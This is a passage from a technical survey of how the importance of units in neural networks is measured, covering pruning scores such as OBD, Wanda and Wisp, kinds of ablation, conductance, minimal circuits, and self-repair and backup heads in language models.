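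Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the effect of deleting a single weight. At the end of training the error is near a minimum, so its slope is about zero and the curvature decides how much a deletion costs. Their estimate, the *saliency* of a weight w, is

s = ½ h w²

where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to w, averaged over the training set. For a connection from unit j to unit i, the second derivative on one input equals c · a_j², where c measures how sharply the error curves as unit i's total changes. The saliency is thus half the average of c · (w · a_j)². If c were the same on every input, this would rank the connections into unit i exactly as Wanda does. Wanda's score can therefore be read as an estimate of the effect of removal, on the assumption that the error is equally sensitive to unit i on all inputs.

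Le Cun and colleagues tested their estimate on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters. After that the prediction was too low, partly because it ignores interactions between deleted weights. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, included those interactions and reported that the simpler methods often remove the wrong weights. On a small network trained to compute "one or the other but not both", their method was the only one of three that deleted the correct weights every time.

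Researchers who study a finished network usually run it with the unit's value replaced. The table shows the main kinds of replacement.

| Kind of ablation | Value that replaces a(x) | What it requires besides x |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | E[a(X)] | A set of inputs |
| Resampled | a(X′), where X′ is a random input | A set of inputs |
| Counterfactual | a(x*), where x* is a suitably altered copy of x | An altered copy of each input |
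| Optimal | The constant that keeps the expected loss lowest | A set of inputs and a loss |

Whichever replacement value the experimenter chooses, the effect can be measured on one input or averaged over many. But only zero ablation can be used to test a unit on one input without referring to any others. If the set of inputs for mean ablation contained only the input being tested, the mean would be the unit's actual value, and no unit would ever have an effect. The same is true of optimal ablation. So if a claim that a unit is irrelevant on one input is based on mean or optimal ablation, it also depends on a wider set of inputs.

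### The measures on the six-unit network

The measures are easy to compare in the six-unit network introduced near the start, because each unit feeds directly into the output. The table assumes inputs spread uniformly over the unit square. Wanda's score is computed with the root-mean-square activation in place of ‖X_j‖. The loss for optimal ablation is the absolute change in the output.

| Average over the unit square | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | u5 | u6 |
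|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Firing frequency (%) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight × input size | 0.58 | 0 | 0.18 | 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Effect of zero ablation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of mean ablation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Effect of resampling | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Effect of optimal ablation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

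Wanda's score and zero ablation rank the units in the same order. The larger disagreement is between zero ablation and the other kinds of ablation, which all give the constant unit u4 an effect of zero. To see why, let μ be a unit's mean activation, σ² its variance and w its weight to the output. The average squared effects are then:

- zero ablation: w²(σ² + μ²)
- mean ablation: w²σ²
- resampling: 2w²σ²

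Zero ablation reflects both the unit's average activation and its variation across inputs. Mean ablation reflects only the variation, and resampling counts the variation twice because the original value and its replacement both vary.

The difference is sharper on single inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), as the table near the start shows, zero ablation changes the output for u1, u4, u5 and u6 but not for the silent u3. By mean ablation, u3 is the only unit that matters at this point. The activations of u1, u4, u5 and u6 happen to equal their averages there, so replacing them with those averages changes nothing. But u3's average is 0.005, so replacing its zero with that average raises the output by 0.05. Mean ablation measures how far a unit is from its average on an input, so it assigns no importance to an active unit at its average level. At (0.5, 1), where u3 is active, the two methods nearly agree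 about it, with zero ablation changing the output by 1 and mean ablation by 0.95.

Suppose an engineer can keep only three of the six connections to the output. Wanda's score would select u4, u5 and u6. But u5 and u6 cancel each other out, so the pruned network would output 2 for every input. Ranking the units by mean ablation would select u1, u5 and u6 instead. If the engineer then replaced the other three units with their averages, the network would compute x1 + 2.05, which differs from the original by only 0.09 on average, even though two of the three connections it keeps cancel each other out.

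### When gradients mislead

In a deeper network, a unit can be active even though zero ablation of it has no effect, because later layers may suppress its signal. Suppose u1's only outgoing connection were to a second unit that computes ReLU(u1 − 2). For inputs in the unit square, u1 is never above 1, so the second unit would always output 0. The activity of u1 would be the same as before, but removing it would not change the network's output.

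The *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to the unit's activation, shows whether a small change in the unit would get through. Multiplying the two gives a quick estimate of the effect of zero ablation:

F(with u) − F(with u set to zero) ≈ u · ∂F/∂u

The estimate is exact if the output is a linear function of u, as it is for all six units in the example. It fails when the slope at the current input is far from the average slope between zero and u. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) draws attention to saturation, where the output has stopped responding to changes in u. Suppose u = 2x and the output is the smaller of u and 1. At x = 1, u is 2 and the output is 1. A small change in u has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but setting u to zero lowers the output to 0. If x is uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of u is 1, so mean ablation leaves the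 output at 1 and agrees with the gradient.

The estimate can also be much too high. If the output is ReLU(u − 1) and u is 1.01, the estimate is 1.01 but removing the unit lowers the output by only 0.01.

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose a measure called *conductance*, which follows the unit and the output along a path. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input in question as α goes from 0 to 1:

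Cond(u) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u)(du/dα) dα

At each step, conductance multiplies the change in the unit by the output's sensitivity to the unit, and the integral adds up the results. It gives 1 in the saturated example and 0.01 in the other, matching zero ablation in both. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. In the six-unit network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the conductances at (0.5, 1) are 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1.5 and −1.5. They sum to 1.5, which equals the output's rise from 2 to 3.5.

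Conductance scores a unit on one input at a time, though researchers can average the scores over many inputs. Like mean ablation, it gives u4 a score of zero, because u4 has the same activation on the baseline input as on every other input. A unit's score on one input therefore depends on which baseline the researcher chose.

To compare the measures, Dhamdhere and colleagues used 100 photographs and an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each measure and photograph, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the filters' scores with the drop in the classifier's score for its top label. The correlation was 0.07 for activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. Among very active filters, activity barely predicted the effect of removal. Active filters could still matter more than silent ones, which were never among the ten. Dhamdhere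 and colleagues also warn that removing filters one at a time favours the gradient estimate, because removing one filter closely resembles measuring a slope.

In another test, they removed filters for each photograph in order of conductance, highest first, until the classifier's answer changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and never more than 16. They also tried an older score that adds up ∂F/∂u along the path but leaves out how much the unit itself changes. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores on that measure changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 photographs.

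### Silent units

Zero ablation of a silent ReLU unit has no effect, even though the unit's silence may carry information. Dhamdhere and colleagues found units that respond to negation in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. We would expect such a unit to be silent on "the film was good", so deleting it would leave the output unchanged. But if the unit had fired, the network might have classified the review as negative. Mean ablation reveals this effect because it sets the unit to its average activation, which acts as a weak signal for "not".

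The right method depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to skip units on this review can skip the negation unit, because the network computes the same answer without it. Someone who wants to know why the network classified the review as positive should count the unit as relevant, because the answer depended on the absence of a "not".

### What the replacement value adds

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a unit's value can do, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never arose in training. Only deletion shows that the network needed the unit. The weak "not" above is an example of spoofing, so Li and Janson would not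 count all of its effect as evidence that the unit matters.

Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_a(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the original model's output, M_a(X) is its output when the unit is fixed at a, and L is the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A random replacement such as resampling picks a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average over the constants it might pick, and the best constant's loss can't be higher than that average. In practice, Li and Janson start from the unit's mean value and improve the constant by gradient descent.

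They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, the rest of the damage is spoofing, so most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the substituted zero.

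They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. Most of the sentence stays the same, so this should cause little spoofing. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports their method on a task that allows such swaps, but some kinds of text have no suitable altered copy.

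A small effect under optimal ablation shows that the model works about as well with a constant in place of the component. Deleting the component may still require another change. For instance, an engineer who deleted u4 would have to adjust the bias.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tried several ways of replacing the individual numbers that attention heads produce, in three language models and an image classifier (ViT). Most of these units vary around zero, but some have a different usual value, and others have two common values, so their mean may be a value they rarely take. The researchers therefore added *peak ablation*, which replaces a unit's value with its most common one. The table shows accuracy, in percent, after they ablated a random half of the units.

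| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Values from random characters or pixels | 26.0 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 18.6 |

The first three replacements did similar damage, as one would expect of units that mostly vary around zero. Resampling did far more. Someone who used it would conclude that half of these units contribute 33 percentage points of Mistral's accuracy, while someone who used peak ablation would conclude that they contribute 9. The resampled values came from nonsense inputs, which makes this version harsher than resampling from ordinary text. But when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90 percent of RoBERTa's units, values from random tokens gave a lower loss than any other replacement.

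### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Some units respond strongly to one recognisable thing, which makes them look important. The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a language model trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews. Its activation alone predicts well whether a review is positive. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained simple classifiers on the model's activations with and without this neuron. The table gives their percentage accuracy on four collections of reviews.

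| Activations available to the classifier | Stanford | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons, and most of these did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Information about sentiment is therefore spread widely through the model, as expected under the third view.

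But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each removal, so it could learn to rely on other neurons. The classifier trained on all the neurons gave the sentiment neuron a very large weight, and deleting the neuron from that classifier without retraining might have done much more harm. The experiment shows that a classifier doesn't need the neuron, but not that the original classifier didn't use it.

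A unit in an image classifier has high *class selectivity* when it responds very differently to one class than to the rest. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that Morcos and colleagues found little correlation between a unit's selectivity and the overall accuracy lost by removing it. But overall accuracy can hide damage to single classes. Amjad and colleagues cite another study in which removing the ten most informative units for a class from one layer lowered the detection rate for that class by more than 40 percent on average.

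Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively in order of their scores. Across a whole network, a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much its removal hurt performance, but within a single layer of ReLU units, more selective units tended to matter more. The two results are compatible because units in later layers tend to be more selective, and Amjad and colleagues suspect that they are also more redundant. Suppose removing two early units with selectivities of 1 and 2 lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, while removing two later units with selectivities of 8 and 9 lowers it by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more selective unit matters more, but across the network the two most selective units matter least. So a score based on activity may be useful for comparing units in the same layer but misleading for comparing units in different layers.

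Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, divided the units in each layer of the image classifier AlexNet into 16 equal-sized groups by selectivity and average activity. Then they set one group at a time to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did by far the most damage. In one layer, this pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, although no removal pushed "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60. Removing the same kind of group also did the most damage in three other image classifiers, but in two of them other groups mattered as well.

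Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each group's activations to find which groups carried information about a class. The most informative groups included those that respond much less to the class than to other things, but removing those groups did no harm. The researchers conclude that a group can carry information that the network doesn't use. But zero ablation made this outcome likely, because they measured damage on images of the class, where those units are already relatively inactive and setting them to zero changes little. Mean ablation would have raised the units' activity on those images and might have given a different result.

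### Keeping the response but not its cause

Even if removal is a better guide than activity, it can select units that had nothing to do with the network's original response to an input. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that this can happen when the important units are found by removing as many others as possible without changing the output.

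Removing an active unit can switch on a silent one. Suppose the output is a + v, where v = ReLU(2 − a), and a is 2 on a given input. Then v is 0 and the output is 2, all of it from a. If someone removes a, v rises to 2 and the output is still 2. A search for the smallest set of units that preserves the output could therefore return v alone, although v was silent in the intact network.

Khakzar and colleagues built a search for extreme cases of this. It repeatedly removes the unit with the smallest estimated effect (gradient times activation), skipping any that are currently silent. They ran it on the image classifier VGG-16, separately for each of 1,000 photographs, until 10 percent of the units remained. About 69 percent of the remaining units had been silent in the original network.

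This search was designed to fail, so the figure shows what can happen when a method aims to preserve the output, not what ordinary pruning does. An existing method with the same aim, which learns a strength for each unit, did much better when all the strengths started at 1. About 8 percent of the units it kept had originally been silent. When the strengths started at random values, the units it kept matched the originally active ones much less closely.

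Khakzar and colleagues instead selected the units with the largest contributions in the intact network, measured by gradient times activation or by a gradient averaged between zero and the unit's actual value. A silent unit scores zero on both measures, so neither can select one while enough active units remain. They then generated images to strongly excite the selected units. For a photograph of figs, the units chosen by contribution produced an image of the figs, while those chosen by most of the pruning methods produced nothing related to the photograph.

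This is good evidence that preserving the output on one input is too weak a test. But excluding silent units also requires assuming, as Khakzar and colleagues explicitly do, that zero means a feature is missing and that a missing feature contributes nothing. One might reject that assumption for the negation unit.

### Pruning tests from 2026

Pruning large language models provides a practical test of these scores, since a score that picks the wrong connections will damage the model. Kong and colleagues asked whether pruning should preserve large activations or differences between activations. Their starting point was a group of neurons that give very different outputs for similar inputs and are unusually sensitive to pruning. One of their methods, Wisp, changes a single term in Wanda's score:

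S = |W_ij| · ‖ΔX_j‖

where ΔX_j lists the differences in unit j's activation between randomly paired inputs. The average squared difference between two random values is twice their variance, so Wisp ignores a unit's usual level and scores only its variation. This is the same change as moving from zero ablation to resampling in the six-unit network. A second version, Wisp+, uses only the 0.5 percent of pairs that the receiving neuron separates most strongly for their distance. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) after each method deleted 50 or 65 percent of the weights.

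| Score used to choose the weights | Llama 2 7B, 50% | Llama 2 7B, 65% | Llama 3.1 8B, 50% | Llama 3.1 8B, 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| Weight size only | 14.89 | about 37,000 | 150.9 | about 34,000 |
| Wanda (weight × activity) | 6.31 | 18.81 | 8.76 | 36.48 |
| Wisp (weight × variation) | 6.25 | 14.61 | 8.62 | 34.90 |
| Wisp+ | 6.25 | 13.17 | 8.50 | 30.09 |

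Pruning leaves a useless model unless the scores take activity into account. Replacing activity with variation brings a smaller gain, which is slight at 50 percent pruning but substantial at 65 percent. Kong and colleagues calibrated the scores and measured perplexity on text from the same collection. At 65 percent pruning, Wisp+ also raised Llama 2 7B's average score on six standard tests from 33.9 to 36.1, but the unpruned model scored 53.2.

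Variation isn't always the better guide. Kong and colleagues pruned one kind of connection at a time in Llama 2 7B, deleting two of every four weights. Wisp+ gave lower perplexity than Wanda for connections into the feed-forward units (6.50 versus 6.79), but higher perplexity for connections out of them (5.73 versus 5.63). The researchers therefore use their scores only for incoming connections.

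Pruning by a score that ignores the usual level can also remove something the network needs. Wisp, for example, would give the connection from u4 a score of zero but wouldn't adjust the bias to make up for its removal. Kong and colleagues had a related problem with a more elaborate method, which adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. Preserving only differences between outputs made the method unstable, because information about their absolute values was lost. They fixed this by mixing in 1 percent of the ordinary measure. On Llama 2 7B at 65 percent pruning, the corrected method had a perplexity of 9.46, compared with 10.64 for SparseGPT, the method it modifies.

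Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked which earlier parts of a language model determine whether a given feed-forward neuron fires. Those parts are the neurons in earlier layers and the individual numbers that attention produces. They score each part s for each target neuron i:

R = (alignment of s with i)² × (variance of s)

The alignment is the dot product of the vector that s adds to the token's list of numbers and the target's incoming weights. It acts as the effective weight w between s and the target, so R is w²σ², the average squared effect of mean ablation on the target's total. The researchers kept the token itself and the highest-scoring parts, and replaced the rest with their averages.

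The tests covered four sizes of GPT-2 and a small Qwen model. With 5 percent of the earlier parts kept, the altered totals still separated active from inactive targets well in most layers. A randomly chosen active case had a higher total than a randomly chosen inactive one with probability above 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Keeping a random 25 percent did worse in the middle layer of each model, where this probability was roughly 0.7 to 0.86.

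The score's success isn't surprising, because it predicts the average effect of mean ablation and the test uses mean ablation. The comparison with simpler scores is more informative. Ranking the parts by variance alone, which gives the same ranking for every target, did markedly worse throughout. Ranking them by alignment alone did almost as well as the full score in three of the five models. A unit's variance is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular neuron depends on it, and a unit that is irrelevant to one neuron may be essential to another.

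Knittel and Pfister also applied the selections in every layer at once, so that errors could build up. Moderate pruning hardly changed perplexity, but the advantage over ranking by variance alone shrank as they kept fewer parts. This happened as the share kept fell from 10 to 5 percent for the two smallest GPT-2 models, and from 25 to 15 percent for Qwen. Because variance is an average, it also understates the importance of a unit such as u3, which fires rarely but matters when it does.

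## Whether units are removed one at a time or together

The effect of removing a unit depends on which other units remain, even when the input and the replacement value are fixed. In the six-unit network, removing u5 makes the output wrong if u6 is still present, but corrects it if u6 has already been removed. Removing units one at a time can therefore give different test results from removing several together.

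### Duplicates, cancelling pairs and backups

The table shows three tiny networks, each with two parts, a and b. All three receive the same input and output 1 when neither part is removed.

| Arrangement | Output | Intact values of a and b | Output without a | Output without b | Output without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | min(1, a + b) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 + a − b | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
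| Backup | a + b, where b = ReLU(1 − a) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing either duplicate leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes it. This depends on the cap at 1, since removing one of two copies that add up would halve their total. Removing both units of the cancelling pair also leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The backup is inactive until a is removed, and then it replaces a.

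The duplicates and the backup give the same outputs in every column, so removal alone can't distinguish them. Measuring their activity in the intact network can, because both duplicates are producing the answer there, whereas the backup contributes nothing until a is removed.

A simple number measures how much two removals depend on each other. If D is the damage to the output, the interaction between a and b is

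I = D(both) − D(a alone) − D(b alone)

The interaction is 0 when the damages simply add up, 1 for the duplicates and the backup, and −2 for the cancelling pair. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure on simulations of the fly's nervous system. The interaction can also be negative without cancellation, when either removal alone destroys the behaviour and leaves nothing for the second to damage. This happened in a simulated walking circuit of 148 neurons, where one pair had an interaction of −0.89. Another 24 pairs, chosen at random, had interactions of exactly 0. Testing random pairs is therefore a poor way to find pairs that interact, and a network with a million units has about 500 billion pairs to search.

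### Four meanings of "smallest circuit"

The logic-gate network of Hadad and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows how much the verdict on a component can depend on the others. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The network combines all six components with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, so the output is x2. A circuit counts as faithful here only if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal.

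| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

Removing any one component from the circuit {v1, v2, v3} makes its output wrong for some inputs, but removing v2 and v3 together does no harm, because v1 alone gives the right output. Without v1, the two copies of x1 cancel and the output is always 0. If only v2 or only v3 is removed, the output is x1 XOR x2, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. The circuit {v2, v4} computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which is x2, and it needs both components to do so. But it is twice as large as {v1} and shares no components with it.

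Of the 64 possible sets of components, 16 are faithful. Each of the six components belongs to exactly 8 of those 16, so v6, which is always 0, appears as often as v1. Unlike the other components, v6 can be added to or removed from any circuit without changing the output.

A search that removes components one at a time can get stuck at a circuit like {v1, v2, v3}. Hadad and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks too, with the example

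y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output, so the search keeps them all, although the last is enough. With 100 such cancelling pairs, it would keep 201 units where one would do. Repeating the search doesn't help. For a network of 1,000 components, going through them again and again until no single one can go may take about 500,000 tests, and the result is still only locally minimal.

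The search does reach a subset-minimal circuit if the test for faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search kept a component c, but the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit without c. When the search tried removing c, every component of that smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the test would have passed, so the search would have removed c. The XOR test isn't monotonic, because adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful.

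Hadad and colleagues show that their certificates are monotonic if they cover every input in a region and every combination of replacement values, and if every combination of the components' possible values can actually occur. The last condition is hard to meet, since units in an ordinary network can't vary independently.

### Vital and degenerate sets

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence neurons in animals. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) uses two terms to describe it. A *degenerate circuit* is a set of neurons that still produces the behaviour when all the others are silent. A *vital set* contains at least one neuron from every degenerate circuit.

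In the XOR network, no single component is vital, because {v1} and {v2, v4} both work and do not overlap. The smallest vital sets are {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}. But removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network spoils the output. Removing components one at a time therefore suggests that all five are essential, although none is vital by itself.

Sharma and Srivastava prove that finding the vital neurons, or the smallest degenerate circuit, is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is for networks with loops, where a neuron's state can depend on its own past, and it holds even if each neuron has at most six connections. Even predicting whether the output neuron of such a network will ever fire is PSPACE-complete. In a network without loops, a single run is enough to find out, so the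 proof does not apply. However, the results of Adolfi and colleagues described earlier show that finding small circuits is hard in those networks too.

Vital sets can also put a lower limit on circuit size. If every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each of certain sets, none can be smaller than the smallest collection of components that does so. Hadad and colleagues used a monotonic test to look for such sets of up to three components, which they call blocking sets. Some of the circuits that their one-at-a-time search found matched this limit, so they were the smallest possible.

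### Compensation in language models

Removing one part of a language model often has less effect than expected. Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Researchers can calculate how much a part directly adds to a token's logit, which is its *direct effect*. If they remove the part and the logit falls by less than that amount, later parts must have made up the difference.

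McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured each layer's direct effect and the damage from removing it, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected the damage to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removal also deprives later layers of information, but for most layers it was smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some feed-forward layers that had been lowering the score of the most likely token also lowered it less after the removal.

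In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear relation between direct effect and compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. Earlier researchers suggested that models learn to compensate because of *dropout*, a training technique that switches off units at random. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout.

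Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on the logit and the drop in the logit when the head is removed, so if the direct effect is 0.5 and the drop is only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

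Some of this repair comes from *normalisation*, a step that divides the running total by a measure of its size. Suppose a token's logit is 10 and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the running total also shrinks by about 2 percent, normalisation scales the rest up to about 9.7. The logit then falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5, although no other part works differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this figure a rough guide.

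Another part of the repair comes from a few neurons that partly cancel the head's output and do less of this cancelling once the head is removed. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head in a smaller model, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16 percent of tokens.

Such results make it unclear what removal measures. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a part is irrelevant, or important but compensated for, if it has a large direct effect but the rest of the model fully makes up for its removal. If a backup takes over, the part was producing the answer in the intact model, even though the model can reach the same answer without it. If another part had been cancelling the removed part's effect and now cancels less, the removed part's net contribution was small to begin with.

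### Backups or counterweights?

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small. For a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

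Gong and colleagues also prove that a silent backup and a useless unit can have the same activation and gradient in the intact network, and the same zero effect when removed alone, so no score that uses only these measurements can separate them. Their method instead measures each head's effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model.

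To check that this wasn't a general reaction to damage, they repeated the test with other groups of three heads whose removal did similar harm. The probability fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method therefore finds backups for particular heads, but someone must first know which heads to remove.

Rushing and Nanda note that these backup heads also copy names when the model processes a wider range of sentences. A backup may be needed for some sentences even if another head makes it unnecessary for others.

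Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent backups are *counterweights*, which oppose a signal all the time and do so less as it weakens, rather than parts that switch on to repair damage. Suppose a part adds 3 to the output and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, for a net of 2. Removing the part also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the output falls by 2 rather than 3. The smaller drop looks like a repair of 1, although nothing has replaced the missing part.

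To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the effect on the answer. The researchers turned this signal down in steps and measured how other components responded. A component that switches on only after serious damage should stay level at first and then change. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

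contribution = constant + slope × λ

where λ is 1 with the normal signal, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with the signal reversed. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, as expected of a counterweight. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test also followed the law, all with negative slopes.

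This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but a linear response doesn't rule out a backup. In the table near the start of this section, b = ReLU(1 − a) rises linearly as a falls from 1 to 0, yet b contributes nothing in the intact network. There is stronger evidence for a counterweight when the neuron already pushes against the answer in the intact network. One neuron in Qwen clearly did this. The model's lead for the right answers, summed over a true and a false statement, was 18.8, and it would have been 5.7 higher without that neuron's contribution. The corresponding neuron in Llama reduced the lead by only 0.1, so it was closer to a silent backup.

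Both kinds of response can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed, one after another, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so.

Partial cancellation is also common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine of the angle between the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. The cosine is 1 for outputs in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular outputs and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, it averaged about −0.2. If two such outputs are equally long, the second undoes a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, one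 of three models examined at several stages of training, the pattern was absent after 5 percent of training and appeared by 21 percent, so the model learned it during training.

### How a search drops one of two working paths

Duplicates and backups can cause a circuit search to miss part of a mechanism. Suppose either of two paths is enough to produce the right answer. A search that starts with the whole network and tests one path at a time discards the first path, because removing it doesn't change the output. It keeps the second, because the network can't produce the right answer with both paths gone. The resulting circuit reproduces the network's output but includes only one of the two paths, and the order of the search determines which one.

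Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), describe such cases with three kinds of gate. The inputs to an AND gate are all necessary, any one input to an OR gate is sufficient, and the inputs to an ADDER gate each contribute a share. The researchers compare two ways of testing the inputs:

- **Noising** starts with the network's normal values and corrupts inputs one by one. It finds every input to an AND gate, but it keeps only one input to an OR gate.
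- **Denoising** starts with corrupted values and restores inputs one by one. It finds every input to an OR gate, because restoring any one brings back the output, but it misses inputs to an AND gate.

Noising and denoising both find the inputs to an ADDER gate, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues run both and compare the results. They class a connection as part of an AND gate if it appears only with noising, an OR gate if it appears only with denoising, and an ADDER gate if it appears with both. In GPT-2 small, cutting one connection to a supposed OR gate had little effect on the output, and cutting two had more. For AND gates, cutting one connection had about as much effect as cutting two.

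This avoids testing every combination, but the classification works well only if the two searches find circuits of similar size. Cancelling pairs also fit none of the three gates, because removing a second input to one of these gates never repairs the damage from removing the first.

Approximations that include interactions can handle cancellation. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) extends the work of Hassibi and Stork by choosing which weights to prune according to their joint effect. For two weights, this kind of approximation estimates the rise in the loss as

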